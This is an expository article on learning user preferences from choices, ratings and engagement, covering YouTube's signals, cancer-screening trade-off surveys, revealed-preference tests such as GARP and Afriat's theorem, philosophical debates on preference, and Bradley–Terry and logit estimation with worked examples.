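# Learning what users prefer from their choices and ratings, and using it to set a system's objective

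## What has to be learned, and from which data

Preference learning means estimating what people want from records of what they choose, click, rate and say. Psychologists had a model of noisy comparisons by 1927, and economists began to infer preferences from purchases in the 1930s. Engineers now use much of the same mathematics to decide what a recommender, a medical classifier or a language model should maximise. All these records are indirect evidence of what people want, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each one.

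YouTube has changed how it judges what viewers want several times. According to its company blog, it first ranked videos by popularity and later took a click as a sign that a video would satisfy the viewer. In 2011 it learned that people often click on a video and then do not watch it. In 2012 it added viewing time, and views immediately dropped by 20%. But people also stay up late watching videos they regret, so YouTube began to ask viewers for ratings of one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Most viewings bring no rating, so a model predicts the missing ones. YouTube also uses likes, dislikes and shares, with weights that vary by viewer. For example, shares count for little if they come from someone who shares everything, even videos they give one star. Suppose a viewer finishes one video without liking it, likes another after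 a minute and gives a third four stars. To decide which of them to recommend more of, an engineer has to set how much a like, a finished video and a four-star rating count relative to one another.

A clinic with software that flags scans for cancer also needs an exchange rate, in this case between missed cancers and false alarms, because a more sensitive setting reduces misses but raises more alarms. The weights that the clinic gives the two errors determine what the software does, but *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022) points out that it is unclear how to turn a doctor's intuition into such numbers. In the Swedish interviews behind *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, participants agreed that a missed cancer was worse than a false alarm and wanted the AI set to high sensitivity. This ranks the two errors but doesn't give a rate,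 since participants might have accepted ten false alarms per cancer found or a thousand.

Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, estimated how many false alarms people treat as equivalent to one missed cancer. They asked 1,018 UK adults to choose nine times between two screening programmes and no screening, given the expected number of deaths, false alarms, missed cancers and other outcomes per thousand people. In the fitted model, each extra missed cancer lowered a programme's appeal by 0.022 and each extra false alarm by 0.002, a ratio of about eleven to one (anywhere from nine to fifteen, because the second figure is rounded). The survey listed deaths separately, so this ratio holds the number of deaths fixed, and a clinic where missed cancers lead to deaths would need a higher one. The ratio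 also depends on the question asked. By the reasoning in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not below, treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

Whether a missed cancer counts as four or eleven times as harmful as a false alarm can change which classifier someone buys. For example, suppose that per thousand people, a sensitive classifier misses 10 cancers and raises 300 false alarms, while a less sensitive one misses 20 and raises 200. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm and each missed cancer as eleven, the sensitive classifier does less harm (410 units against 420). If each missed cancer counts as four, the less sensitive one does less harm (280 against 340).

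### Preferences, utilities and what the numbers mean

A preference relation is a set of verdicts on pairs. For any options $a$ and $b$, it settles whether a person likes $a$ at least as much as $b$, written $a \succsim b$. Theorists usually require the relation to be complete (every pair gets a verdict) and transitive (if $a \succsim b$ and $b \succsim c$, then $a \succsim c$). Real choices can break these rules, and economists have tests for that. Where the rules hold over a finite list of options, there is always a utility function, also called a preference function, that gives each option a number so that

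$$u(a) \ge u(b) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad a \succsim b .$$

There are in fact endlessly many. Suppose that a viewer prefers a cooking tutorial to match highlights, and match highlights to a prank video.

| | Tutorial | Highlights | Prank |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| $v$ | 100 | 2 | 1 |

The three videos have the same order in both rows, so both rows predict the same choice from any selection of them. Replacing $u$ with $f(u)$, for any increasing function $f$, also leaves the predictions unchanged, because $f(u(a)) > f(u(b))$ holds exactly when $u(a) > u(b)$ does. A utility function is ordinal if only the order of its values has meaning.

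In a cardinal utility function, the sizes of the differences between values matter as well as their order. Only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so $\alpha u + \beta$ with $\alpha > 0$ describes the same preferences as $u$. Suppose the viewer can have either the highlights for certain or a coin flip between the tutorial and the prank. If $u$ is the right cardinal scale, the flip has an expected utility of $(3+1)/2 = 2$, the same as the highlights. Under $v$, the flip has an expected utility of 50.5 and the highlights have a utility of 2. A recommender constantly faces choices like this because it never knows for certain how a viewer will respond to a video.

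The gaps in value between responses also matter when a developer adds up wins and losses across many cases. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with two language models and three prompts. Model B gives a slightly better-styled answer on two prompts, each worth 0.2, while Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on the third, worth 100. Counting wins puts B ahead even though A's advantage is worth far more. The paper proves that no training method that uses only verdicts of the form "this response is better than that one" can always find the model its developer would prefer.

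The theorem covers only comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, which contain no information about how much one prompt matters relative to another. Comparisons between packages of outcomes can provide an exchange rate. Each programme in the screening survey combined deaths, missed cancers and false alarms, so a person who picked one programme over another was trading missed cancers against false alarms, and enough such choices determine a rate even if nobody states a magnitude. A designer who needs an exchange rate can therefore ask people for magnitudes or build the trade-off into the options.

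Three more terms recur in this subject. The choice set is the set of options a person could have picked. In the survey it had three members. On a video homepage it is harder to define, since the viewer may never have looked at the bottom row and could also have closed the app. A metric is a formula that scores a classifier from its confusion matrix, which gives the shares of cases that are true positives (TP), false positives, false negatives and true negatives (TN). The simplest metrics are weighted sums such as $w_1\,TP + w_2\,TN$, and Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, learn the weights by questioning the practitioner. An objective is the quantity that builders make a system maximise, which need not be anybody's utility function. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring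 Value*, observe that people reply to posts that anger them and watch addictive videos out of temptation, so a system that maximises replies or minutes watched maximises something other than what its users value.

### What each kind of data records

| Data | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Single choice | One option beat the rest of the choice set | The order among the rest, the margin, and which options the person noticed |
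| Pairwise comparison | The order of two options | The size of the gap, and whether either option is any good |
| Ranking | The order of every pair on a list (ten pairs for five items) | The gaps, and the point below which the person wants none of them |
| Rating | A rough level on a scale | What this person means by four stars, and everything they did not rate |
| Engagement (clicks, likes, replies, viewing time) | What people did, in huge quantity and without asking them | Why they did it |
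| Survey answer | A judgement on the very question the designer cares about | The people who did not answer, and what they would do in practice |

The *Conclusion* to Stanford's textbook on learning from human preferences describes pairwise comparisons as reliable but expensive, and signals such as clicks and viewing time as cheap but noisy. Noise is arguably the lesser problem with engagement data, because it averages out as records accumulate. Users also engage with things they dislike, for example by replying angrily, and collecting more records doesn't correct for that.

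A single comparison shows only which option a user prefers. *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (2026) states formally that once the learner knows which option won, purely ordinal feedback carries no information about the size of the difference. Repeated comparisons can carry some of this information if people waver more between options that are close in utility. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual tool for paired choices, relies on a version of that assumption, which Whitfill and Slocum doubt. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so people choose the better answer about as often in both cases even though the medical choice matters far more. Preference datasets for language models also typically contain only one comparison for each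 pair of answers, so there is no frequency to observe.

Ratings seem to show how strongly users prefer one option to another, and Stanford classes them as cardinal, with a warning about calibration. Whitfill and Slocum disagree because one star out of five is not five times less good than five stars. But cardinal utility doesn't require meaningful ratios, since its zero point is arbitrary. A stronger objection is that the step from one star to two may not equal the step from four to five, or may not do so for everyone. YouTube's rule of counting only four and five stars avoids assuming equal steps, but it assumes that all viewers draw the line between three and four in the same place. Train's *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* lists picking a number from 1 to 5 as an example of choice from a set, alongside buying one of several competing products. On this view, a star rating is a choice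 among five labels, and the distances between the labels also have to be estimated.

Whitfill and Slocum's own remedy is to ask labellers how much they would pay to swap one answer for a better one. Five labellers did this for more than 25,000 pairs, and reported that it took them roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. On pairs kept out of training, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons alone, so the amounts were more than noise. Whether they measure utility is less clear, because the labellers never actually paid and the comparison-only model had no dollar amounts to learn from.

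### What people do and what they say

Observers infer revealed preferences from what people do, while people report stated preferences when asked. The same form of data can record either kind. Respondents to Dennison and colleagues' survey chose a screening programme from a list, but none of them went for a scan afterwards, so their answers are stated preferences.

Users' declared interests contain some information about what they click, but not a great deal. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the interests that 698 news readers had declared with the articles they clicked. For 77% of readers, the category they clicked most was among their declared interests, compared with 62% when the declared interests were shuffled among readers. Over the whole set of top categories, the overlap (shared categories divided by all categories on either list) averaged 0.23, against 0.16 after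 shuffling.

People do not always state lofty preferences and act on low ones, which is the pattern critics of engagement expect. From the survey answers, Dennison and colleagues predicted that 9–50% of people would take up a programme with the benefits and harms of breast screening, but in England 70% attend. For colorectal screening they predicted 78–87%, and 72% attend. They point out that real attendance also depends on attitudes to the health service and to the test itself, and that their sample included adults whom no programme would invite. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports the more familiar pattern in 20 young Americans, who wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The researchers had screened out the four people who showed no such gap, so the study is evidence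 about how people explain the gap to themselves, not about how common it is.

### Identifiability, and three questions

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Suppose that a service wants to predict how highly viewers value a video from whether they liked it and whether they finished it (1 for yes, 0 for no), and that in its records viewers like exactly the videos they finish. Then these two formulas fit equally well:

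$$\text{value} = 2 \times \text{liked} + 3 \times \text{finished}$$
$$\text{value} = 4 \times \text{liked} + 1 \times \text{finished}$$

Both formulas give 5 for a video that the viewer liked and finished and 0 for any other video in the records, so more records of the same kind would not distinguish them. A single viewer who finished a video without liking it would be enough, because the formulas would then give 3 and 1. Without such a case, the records identify only the sum of the weights. If neither weight can be negative, each must lie between 0 and 5, so each is partially identified. Utilities estimated from choices have a mild form of this problem. As Stanford's *Glossary* notes, they are typically identifiable only up to location and scale, so the analyst has to fix a zero and a unit by convention.

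People often treat three separate questions as one: whether the model predicts users' choices, whether it recovers the utility function behind those choices, and whether that utility is worth maximising.

Prediction is the easiest to check. YouTube keeps some survey answers out of training and compares them with its model's predictions. A model of paired choices is usually checked for calibration, which means that among the pairs where it gives one option a 70% chance, that option should win about 70% of the time. Both formulas above would pass any such check on the existing records. They give different results once the service moves the like button and viewers start to finish videos without pressing it, and a system that acts on its estimates tends to cause such changes.

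Recovering preferences is harder, because people's answers can be regular and still reflect something else. In the screening survey, 80% of participants in one sample and 63% in the other found the task difficult. Dennison and colleagues included no internal checks on the answers, and they acknowledge that false alarms may have outweighed overdiagnosis (treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm) simply because people did not understand the terms. A model could predict those answers very well but have learned people's misunderstanding of the terms instead of their preferences.

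Even a perfectly recovered utility function may be the wrong thing to maximise. YouTube accepts that some viewers are very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but declines to recommend such videos widely. In the screening survey, about two-thirds of people belonged to groups that, according to the model, would choose screening over no screening with a probability above 76% even if it prevented no cancers and no deaths. Dennison and colleagues conclude that policymakers have to establish the benefit themselves, because most of the people they invite will accept without weighing the harms. This conclusion rests on a judgement about what a health service is for, which cannot be learned from more choice data.

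In the case studies in *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), platforms name an outcome they want, turn it into a metric, and adjust their recommendations by that metric. The second step takes much more work when the metric is learned from users. The builder has to test whether users' choices fit any utility function, estimate one from noisy choices and incomplete ratings, and identify what the data can't determine. Users will disagree with each other and sometimes contradict their own past choices, so the builder needs rules for handling both before converting the estimate into a classifier's metric or a recommender's objective. The builder then has to check the result before launch and again once users have begun to respond to it.

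## Testing whether choices fit any utility function

A utility function can describe a person's choices only if the choices do not contradict each other. Economists have an exact test for this, which grew out of Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal to start from what people buy. Most economists then thought that nobody could measure utility, and Samuelson complained that even their most modern work showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". Under his rule, if a person buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, they should never buy the second bundle when they could have afforded the first. This rule is called the weak axiom of revealed preference, and anyone with a record of prices and quantities can check it.

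Suppose a shopper buys apples and pears by the kilo. On Monday apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and the shopper buys one kilo of apples and two of pears, written (1,2). On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys (2,1).

| | Cost of (1,2) | Cost of (2,1) | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, prices (1,2) | 5 | 4 | (1,2) |
| Tuesday, prices (2,1) | 4 | 5 | (2,1) |

On both days the shopper paid 5 and passed up the other basket, which cost 4. If the shopper always likes having more fruit, Monday's purchase implies that (1,2) is better and Tuesday's implies that (2,1) is better, so no utility function fits both.

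The proviso is necessary because a person who doesn't care what they get could buy anything. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) points out that a utility function that gives every bundle the same number fits any record. If more is always better, a shopper who passes up a cheaper basket could have bought it with a little extra fruit, so it must be strictly worse than the one they bought. If the two baskets cost the same, the shopper may have been indifferent. The argument can fail for goods that come only in whole units. A person with 3 to spend, who buys one unit of the first good at prices (3,2) and one unit of the second at prices (2,3), seems to contradict themselves in the same way as the fruit shopper. But they may like the two goods equally and have no use for the 1 they would save. The test works again if they can spend the change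 on something divisible, even if the record leaves it out.

Contradictions can also run through more than two purchases. Write $p_i$ for the prices on occasion $i$, $x_i$ for the bundle bought, and $p_i \cdot x_j$ for what bundle $x_j$ would have cost at those prices. Then $x_i \,R\, x_j$ means that $x_j$ cost no more than $x_i$ on occasion $i$, and $x_i \,P\, x_j$ means that it cost strictly less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids any cycle

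$$x_1 \,R\, x_2 \,R\, \dots \,R\, x_K \quad\text{with}\quad x_K \,P\, x_1 .$$

Checking every pair of purchases is enough to test whether choices fit a utility function when there are only two goods, but with three or more, a shopper's choices can pass every pairwise check and still form a longer cycle, such as preferring bundle A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Hal Varian turned the axiom into a routine procedure in 1982:

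1. For every pair of occasions, compare $p_i \cdot x_i$ with $p_i \cdot x_j$, and draw an arrow from $i$ to $j$ if $x_j$ cost no more.
2. Wherever arrows lead from $i$ to $k$ and from $k$ to $j$, add an arrow from $i$ to $j$. Continue until there is nothing to add.
3. For every arrow from $i$ to $j$, check whether $x_i$ cost strictly less than $x_j$ on occasion $j$. If it did, the choices violate GARP.

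The second step takes the most computation. The number of operations it needs is roughly the cube of the number of purchases, so a thousand purchases take about a billion simple operations, which a laptop can do in seconds.

### From consistent choices to a utility function

It is easy to see that anyone who maximises a utility function of this kind will pass the test. Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967: for any finite record that passes, there is a utility function that the purchases maximise. The theorem works through a set of inequalities. A record satisfies GARP exactly when there are numbers $u_i$ and positive numbers $\lambda_i$ such that, for every pair of occasions,

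$$u_j \le u_i + \lambda_i \, p_i \cdot (x_j - x_i).$$

Here $u_i$ is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion $i$, $p_i \cdot (x_j - x_i)$ is how much more $x_j$ would have cost on that occasion, and $\lambda_i$ converts that money into utility. If $x_j$ was cheaper, the last term is negative, so $u_j$ must be lower than $u_i$. If $x_j was more expensive, $u_j$ can be higher than $u_i$, but only by as much as the extra money was worth. The $\lambda_i$ must be positive because otherwise setting them all to zero and making all the $u_i$ equal would satisfy the inequalities for any record of purchases.

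For the fruit shopper, the inequalities are $u_2 \le u_1 - \lambda_1$ and $u_1 \le u_2 - \lambda_2$. Adding them gives $0 \le -\lambda_1 - \lambda_2$, which is impossible. Now suppose that on Tuesday, when pears were cheap, the shopper had bought (1,3) instead. This also costs 5 on Tuesday, but it would have cost 7 on Monday, so the inequalities become

$$u_2 \le u_1 + 2\lambda_1, \qquad u_1 \le u_2 - \lambda_2 .$$

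One solution is $u_1 = 0$, $u_2 = 1$ and $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$. To get a utility for every possible basket, Afriat took the lowest of the limits that the separate purchases set:

$$U(x) = \min_i \{\, u_i + \lambda_i \, p_i \cdot (x - x_i) \,\}.$$

With $a$ kilos of apples and $b$ of pears, this is the smaller of $a + 2b - 5$ and $2a + b - 4$. It gives 0 to Monday's basket and 1 to Tuesday's. Any basket $y$ that the shopper could afford on day $i$ has $p_i \cdot (y - x_i) \le 0$, so its utility is at most $u_i$. The inequalities guarantee that the basket the shopper bought that day has utility exactly $u_i$, so no basket they could afford had higher utility.

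The resulting function is continuous, increasing and concave, which roughly means that extra fruit adds less and less. GARP doesn't require concavity, but any finite record of this kind that satisfies GARP fits a concave function, so no such record can show that a consistent shopper lacks diminishing returns. Many other functions also fit the same purchases. For example, if $u_2$ is 2 instead of 1, the inequalities still hold, and $U$ becomes the smaller of $a + 2b - 5$ and $2a + b - 3$. The original function ranks (2.5, 2) above (1, 3), but the new one ranks it below. A builder who uses either one to recommend baskets is therefore partly guessing.

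### How large a contradiction is, and how easily anyone could pass

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and one careless purchase can be enough to make a record fail. Dziewulski and colleagues note that failures are very common in real data. Afriat's efficiency index, proposed in 1973, measures how much an analyst has to relax the test before a record passes. The analyst picks a number $e$ between 0 and 1 and counts a purchase as evidence that the person liked the chosen bundle at least as much as another only if the other bundle cost no more than $e$ times what the person spent. The index is the highest $e$ at which the contradictions disappear. In the original example, each rejected bundle cost 4 when the shopper spent 5. The two purchases contradict each other at any $e$ above 0.8 but not at 0.8 itself, so the index is 0.8.

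An index of 0.8 means that some utility function ranks each purchase at least as high as everything costing up to 80% of the money spent. Economists often describe the remaining 20% as waste, since a shopper with a fixed utility function could have done as well for 20% less. The index depends only on the worst contradiction, so a thousand more purchases that contradicted nothing would leave it at 0.8. It also doesn't identify the purchase at fault. Houtman and Maks suggested in 1985 finding the largest consistent set of purchases, which here is one out of two. Their measure doesn't account for the size of a contradiction, so it can discard a purchase that is off by a penny just as it can one that is off by half the budget.

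A high score means little if almost anybody would get one. Suppose the shopper had faced Monday's prices on both days but had twice as much money on Tuesday. They couldn't have afforded Tuesday's basket on Monday, so Monday's purchase couldn't contradict it, and they would pass the test no matter what they bought. Household spending records can look like this when incomes rise and relative prices hardly change. Purchases can contradict each other only when the budgets cross, meaning that each budget contains bundles the other doesn't.

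Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987 measuring the test's power by running it on simulated shoppers who choose at random. In the fruit example, suppose a random shopper spends 5 each day and is equally likely to spend any share of it on apples. The two purchases contradict each other only if the shopper spends less than a third on apples on Monday and less than a third on pears on Tuesday. The chance of both is $1/3 \times 1/3$, or about 11%. Eight out of nine random shoppers would pass, so passing is very weak evidence that somebody has a utility function.

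Experimenters can choose budgets that cross often. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked 176 students to divide tokens between themselves and a stranger at least eight times, and varied how much a token was worth to each person. Only 18 students (about 10%) violated GARP, while more than three-quarters of random choosers would have. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) asked 1,182 Dutch adults to divide a budget between two accounts in each of 25 rounds, at varying prices. Participants knew that only one account would pay out and that each was equally likely to. The average efficiency index was 0.881, which means that a typical participant's budgets had to shrink by about 12% before the contradictions disappeared. An index one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, so the index seems to reflect something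 about how people handle money outside the laboratory. Scores from experiments of different lengths aren't comparable, however, because every extra round is another chance to contradict an earlier choice.

Consistent choices can also be foolish. A participant who put everything into the first account in all 25 rounds, whatever the prices, would get a perfect score of 1, even though the same money would sometimes have bought twice as much in the other account, which was just as likely to pay. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a stricter test that detects this mistake by also requiring the utility function to rank better gambles above worse ones. The analyst has to supply that ranking, because GARP does not specify which gambles are better.

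### Choices from menus

Clicks and comparisons rarely involve budgets, but a very similar test applies to them. Marcel Richter showed in 1966 that it works for any kind of option. The analyst draws an arrow from the chosen option to every other option on the menu and looks for a cycle. For example, suppose that a viewer makes three clicks:

| Menu | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Tutorial, highlights, prank | Tutorial |
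| Highlights, prank, news | Highlights |
| News, tutorial | News |

No two of these clicks contradict each other directly, but together they form a cycle that puts the tutorial above the highlights, the highlights above the news, and the news above the tutorial. Without the third click, the analyst could put the videos in an order that fits every arrow and get a utility function by numbering them from the bottom: prank 1, news 2, highlights 3, tutorial 4.

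The menu test has to assume that a viewer strictly prefers the video they click to the ones they skip. Without this assumption, any log would fit a viewer who likes all videos equally. Prices make the assumption unnecessary, because a shopper who passes up a cheaper basket could have saved money by taking it, and so must like it strictly less. A viewer has no such saving to give up, and may like a skipped video just as much as the one they clicked. Richter's version of the test avoids the assumption by using the full set of options that a person finds acceptable on each menu, but a click log usually contains only one. Afriat's index can't be used on clicks, because it measures waste in money and no money is spent. Houtman and Maks's measure can still be used, and here dropping one of the three clicks removes the cycle.

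The test's power to detect inconsistent choices depends on how much the menus overlap. If a person flips a coin for each of the three pairs of three videos, their choices form a cycle, and so fail the test, only one time in four. The ten pairs of five videos have 1,024 possible sets of answers, of which 120 match some ranking, so random choices pass about 12% of the time. Ten well-chosen questions are therefore a much better test than a long click log in which a viewer rarely sees the same two videos together more than once. Pooling the logs of many viewers would produce plenty of overlap, but two consistent people with opposite tastes would look like one person with inconsistent choices.

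A cycle also doesn't show what caused it. The viewer's tastes may have changed, they may have clicked carelessly (statistical models of choice allow for such noise), or they may never have seen the tutorial on the third menu because it was below the edge of the screen.

### Whether preference is anything beyond choice

That last explanation is central to a long dispute about what these tests measure. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, describes Samuelson's programme as a project to eliminate utility from economics that ended up producing tools for deriving it. Houthakker showed in 1950 that a stronger condition on purchases has exactly the same consequences for demand as utility theory, and Afriat then showed how to calculate a utility function from a finite record of purchases. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, doubts that Samuelson was ever firmly committed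 to eliminating utility, and finds him defending ordinal utility from around the middle of 1938. Many economists still hold that a preference is only a pattern in someone's choices. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the opposite view, that preferences are real states of mind which scientists infer from behaviour, much as physicists infer electrons.

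The best-known objection to equating preference with choice is that choices also depend on beliefs. Beck borrows an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he mistakes it for avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will predict his later choices badly. An observer needs to know what Sam thought he was eating to infer what he prefers. Hausman (2000) concluded that economists should abandon revealed preference.

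Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) accepts that beliefs matter but denies that this defeats the theory. She argues that economists should describe the options as the person understood them, so that Sam chose avocado cream, and can then treat preference as a pattern in choices among options described this way. As Beck presents her proposal, a description should include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change what the person chooses. Beck replies that these are simply the features the person's preferences respond to, and that Thoma therefore brings preferences back under another name. Beck's reply seems right as a point about definitions, but the two sides remain close in practice, since neither would infer what Sam likes from his choice of the wasabi without first asking what he thought it was.

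Amartya Sen's objection goes further, because it applies even when everyone knows what the options are. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that judging whether choices are consistent requires referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms. In an example of his that *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* retells, a guest declines the last apple on the table out of politeness but would take one if there were two. The guest therefore picks nothing over an apple from one menu and an apple over nothing from the other, which violates the weak axiom.

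A defender of revealed preference can answer that "the last apple" and "an apple when another is left" are different options, which removes the contradiction. But an analyst who can redescribe options freely can remove every contradiction, since menus that share no options can never produce a cycle. The test therefore needs a limit on which differences count, and a record of choices doesn't provide one. Thoma's rule excludes differences that have no effect on choice, but a difference that separates two contradictory choices will always seem to have had an effect. To rule out a redescription, the analyst needs further choices or some knowledge of why people choose as they do, and Sen argues that further choices alone won't be enough.

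The dispute is also about explanation. If preferring coffee just means choosing it, then a preference for coffee can't be what causes the choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation can work by fitting many choices into one pattern, without naming a cause. Beck thinks that economists can learn something about the causes of choices if they treat preferences as states of mind, and adapts another of Thoma's examples to show this. A woman drinks coffee on ordinary mornings and tea before important meetings, because coffee makes her nervous. An economist who watches her only on ordinary mornings can fit all her choices with a utility function that always ranks coffee higher. That function summarizes the record perfectly, but it is wrong as a claim about what makes her choose, because it implies that she would choose coffee even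 before an important meeting. An economist who takes preferences to be mere patterns in choice avoids this error only by making no claim about causes, which Beck counts as a loss of explanation.

Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, adds that people have preferences about things they never get to choose, such as who wins an election. A voter chooses a ballot paper, and that choice makes sense only in light of the outcome they want. Similarly, users of a platform can pick among the videos in a feed, but they often can't pick a feed built on different principles because nobody offers one. Their clicks therefore don't show what they would think of such a feed.

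The clicks that YouTube relied on before 2012 can reflect a mistake much like Sam's. A viewer who clicks on a misleading thumbnail and leaves after ten seconds chose the video they expected. Their clicks may pass the menu test without any cycles and fit a utility function, but that function will rank thumbnails and titles rather than the videos themselves.

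## Estimating utility from noisy choices

A viewer who picks the tutorial over the highlights on nine evenings and the highlights on the tenth fails the menu test, just as a viewer who picks at random probably would. A random utility model treats the tenth evening as noise, and uses the frequency of such reversals to estimate how far apart the two videos are. Each option $i$ has a fixed utility $u_i$, and on each occasion the person picks the option with the highest value of

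$$U_i = u_i + \varepsilon_i ,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is a random error.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927, with normally distributed errors. He had in mind a person whose perception of the same object varies from moment to moment. In *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, the economist Daniel McFadden instead attributes the errors to features of a house that matter to buyers but that the analyst didn't observe. So if A wins 75 of 100 comparisons, one person may be choosing A three times out of four, or three people in four may always choose A. The formulas are the same in both cases, and we can't tell which is true from data with only one choice per person.

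### From noise to choice probabilities

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard model for pairs in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had already used it in 1929. Each option has a positive strength $\gamma_i$, and wins in proportion to it:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}, \qquad u_i = \ln \gamma_i .$$

The odds of choosing $i$ over $j$ are $\gamma_i/\gamma_j$, so the log-odds are the difference in utilities.

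R. Duncan Luce extended the formula to larger menus in 1959. As Rodríguez explains, Luce started from the requirement that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is on the menu. Under this rule, an analyst can pick any option as a reference, give it a strength of 1, and set every other option's strength to its odds against the reference. The chance of choosing an option from any menu is then its strength divided by the total strength of all the options on that menu.

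McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a working paper that became a book chapter in 1974, connected this formula to utility maximisation. The link depends on the shape of the noise. Suppose that the errors are independent and that each falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$, which statisticians call the Gumbel distribution. If option $i$ turns out to be worth $t$ on some occasion, each rival $j$ is worth less than $t$ with probability $\exp(-e^{u_j - t})$. Multiplying these probabilities together with the density of $U_i$ at $t$, and integrating over all values of $t$, gives

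$$P(i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{u_i - t} \exp\Big(-e^{-t} \sum_j e^{u_j}\Big)\, dt = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}} .$$

(Substituting $s = e^{-t}$ turns the integral into that of a simple exponential.) This is the multinomial logit model, which reduces to Bradley–Terry when there are two options.

Gumbel noise is attractive mainly because the integral has a simple solution. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, notes that most distributions from the same family give no usable formula. Normal errors don't either for menus of three or more options, and McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, called the numerical calculation prohibitive for more than five. Faster computers and simulation have since made it feasible.

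### Fitting the model

The likelihood of a set of utilities is the probability of the recorded choices if those utilities were correct. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times that $i$ beat $j$, its logarithm is

$$\ell(u) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}} .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $u_i$ to zero shows that, at the maximum, each option's expected number of wins equals the number it actually won.

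Suppose that A beats B in 75 of 100 comparisons and B beats C in 60 of 100. The odds are 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so the fitted utility gaps are $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ between A and B and $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ between B and C. The model adds these gaps to predict how often A would beat C, even if nobody has compared them. The total is $\ln 4.5 \approx 1.50$, so A should beat C with probability $4.5/5.5$, or about 81.8%. Thurstone's normal errors give 82.3%, so the choice between the two kinds of noise hardly matters here.

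With more options, a computer has to find the maximum step by step. The log-likelihood is concave, which means that it has no false peaks, and any method that keeps climbing will reach the top if there is one. Zermelo's method starts with equal strengths and repeatedly replaces each one by

$$\gamma_i \leftarrow \frac{\text{wins of } i}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(\gamma_i + \gamma_j)},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$. In the example, the first round gives A, B and C strengths of 1.5, 0.85 and 0.8, and further rounds bring them to the ratio 4.5 : 1.5 : 1. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a review of current theory, describe a rearrangement of this formula from 2023 that usually converges much faster. They also point out that the Elo ratings used in chess climb the same likelihood, one game at a time.

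Now suppose someone does compare A with C 100 times, and A wins only 55. Chance is a poor explanation. With samples of this size, the 95% interval around the predicted 82% runs from about 71% to 89%, and the result is about three and a half standard errors from the prediction on the log-odds scale. A different noise distribution wouldn't explain the result either. If the probability of a win depends only on the utility gap and rises with it, A must beat C at least 75% of the time, the rate at which it beats B. Fang and colleagues call this property strong stochastic transitivity, and it holds for a family of models that includes Thurstone's and Bradley and Terry's.

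A result of 55% would still fit the order A, B, C, since a majority prefers the earlier option in every pair. But it would show that one number per option isn't enough to predict how often each option wins. People may judge different pairs by different features, for example, or the data may pool people who want different things.

### Utilities from features

A recommender that estimates a separate utility for each video has no estimate for a video that nobody has compared yet. The usual solution is to model utility as a function of features. In the simplest version, $u_i = \beta_1 x_{i1} + \beta_2 x_{i2} + \dots$, where the $x$ values describe the option (its length, topic or price) and the analyst estimates the weights $\beta$. The log-likelihood is still concave, and the analyst can use the fitted weights to score any option with known features.

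Features can also describe the circumstances of a choice. Suppose a service shows two videos side by side, and A beats B 80% of the time when A is on the left but 60% of the time when it is on the right. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41. Half their sum, 0.90, is the utility gap, and half their difference, 0.49, is the advantage of being on the left. Without that advantage, A would win about 71% of the time. The service can separate the two effects only because it sometimes swaps the positions; if A had always been on the left, the estimate of its utility would have included the advantage.

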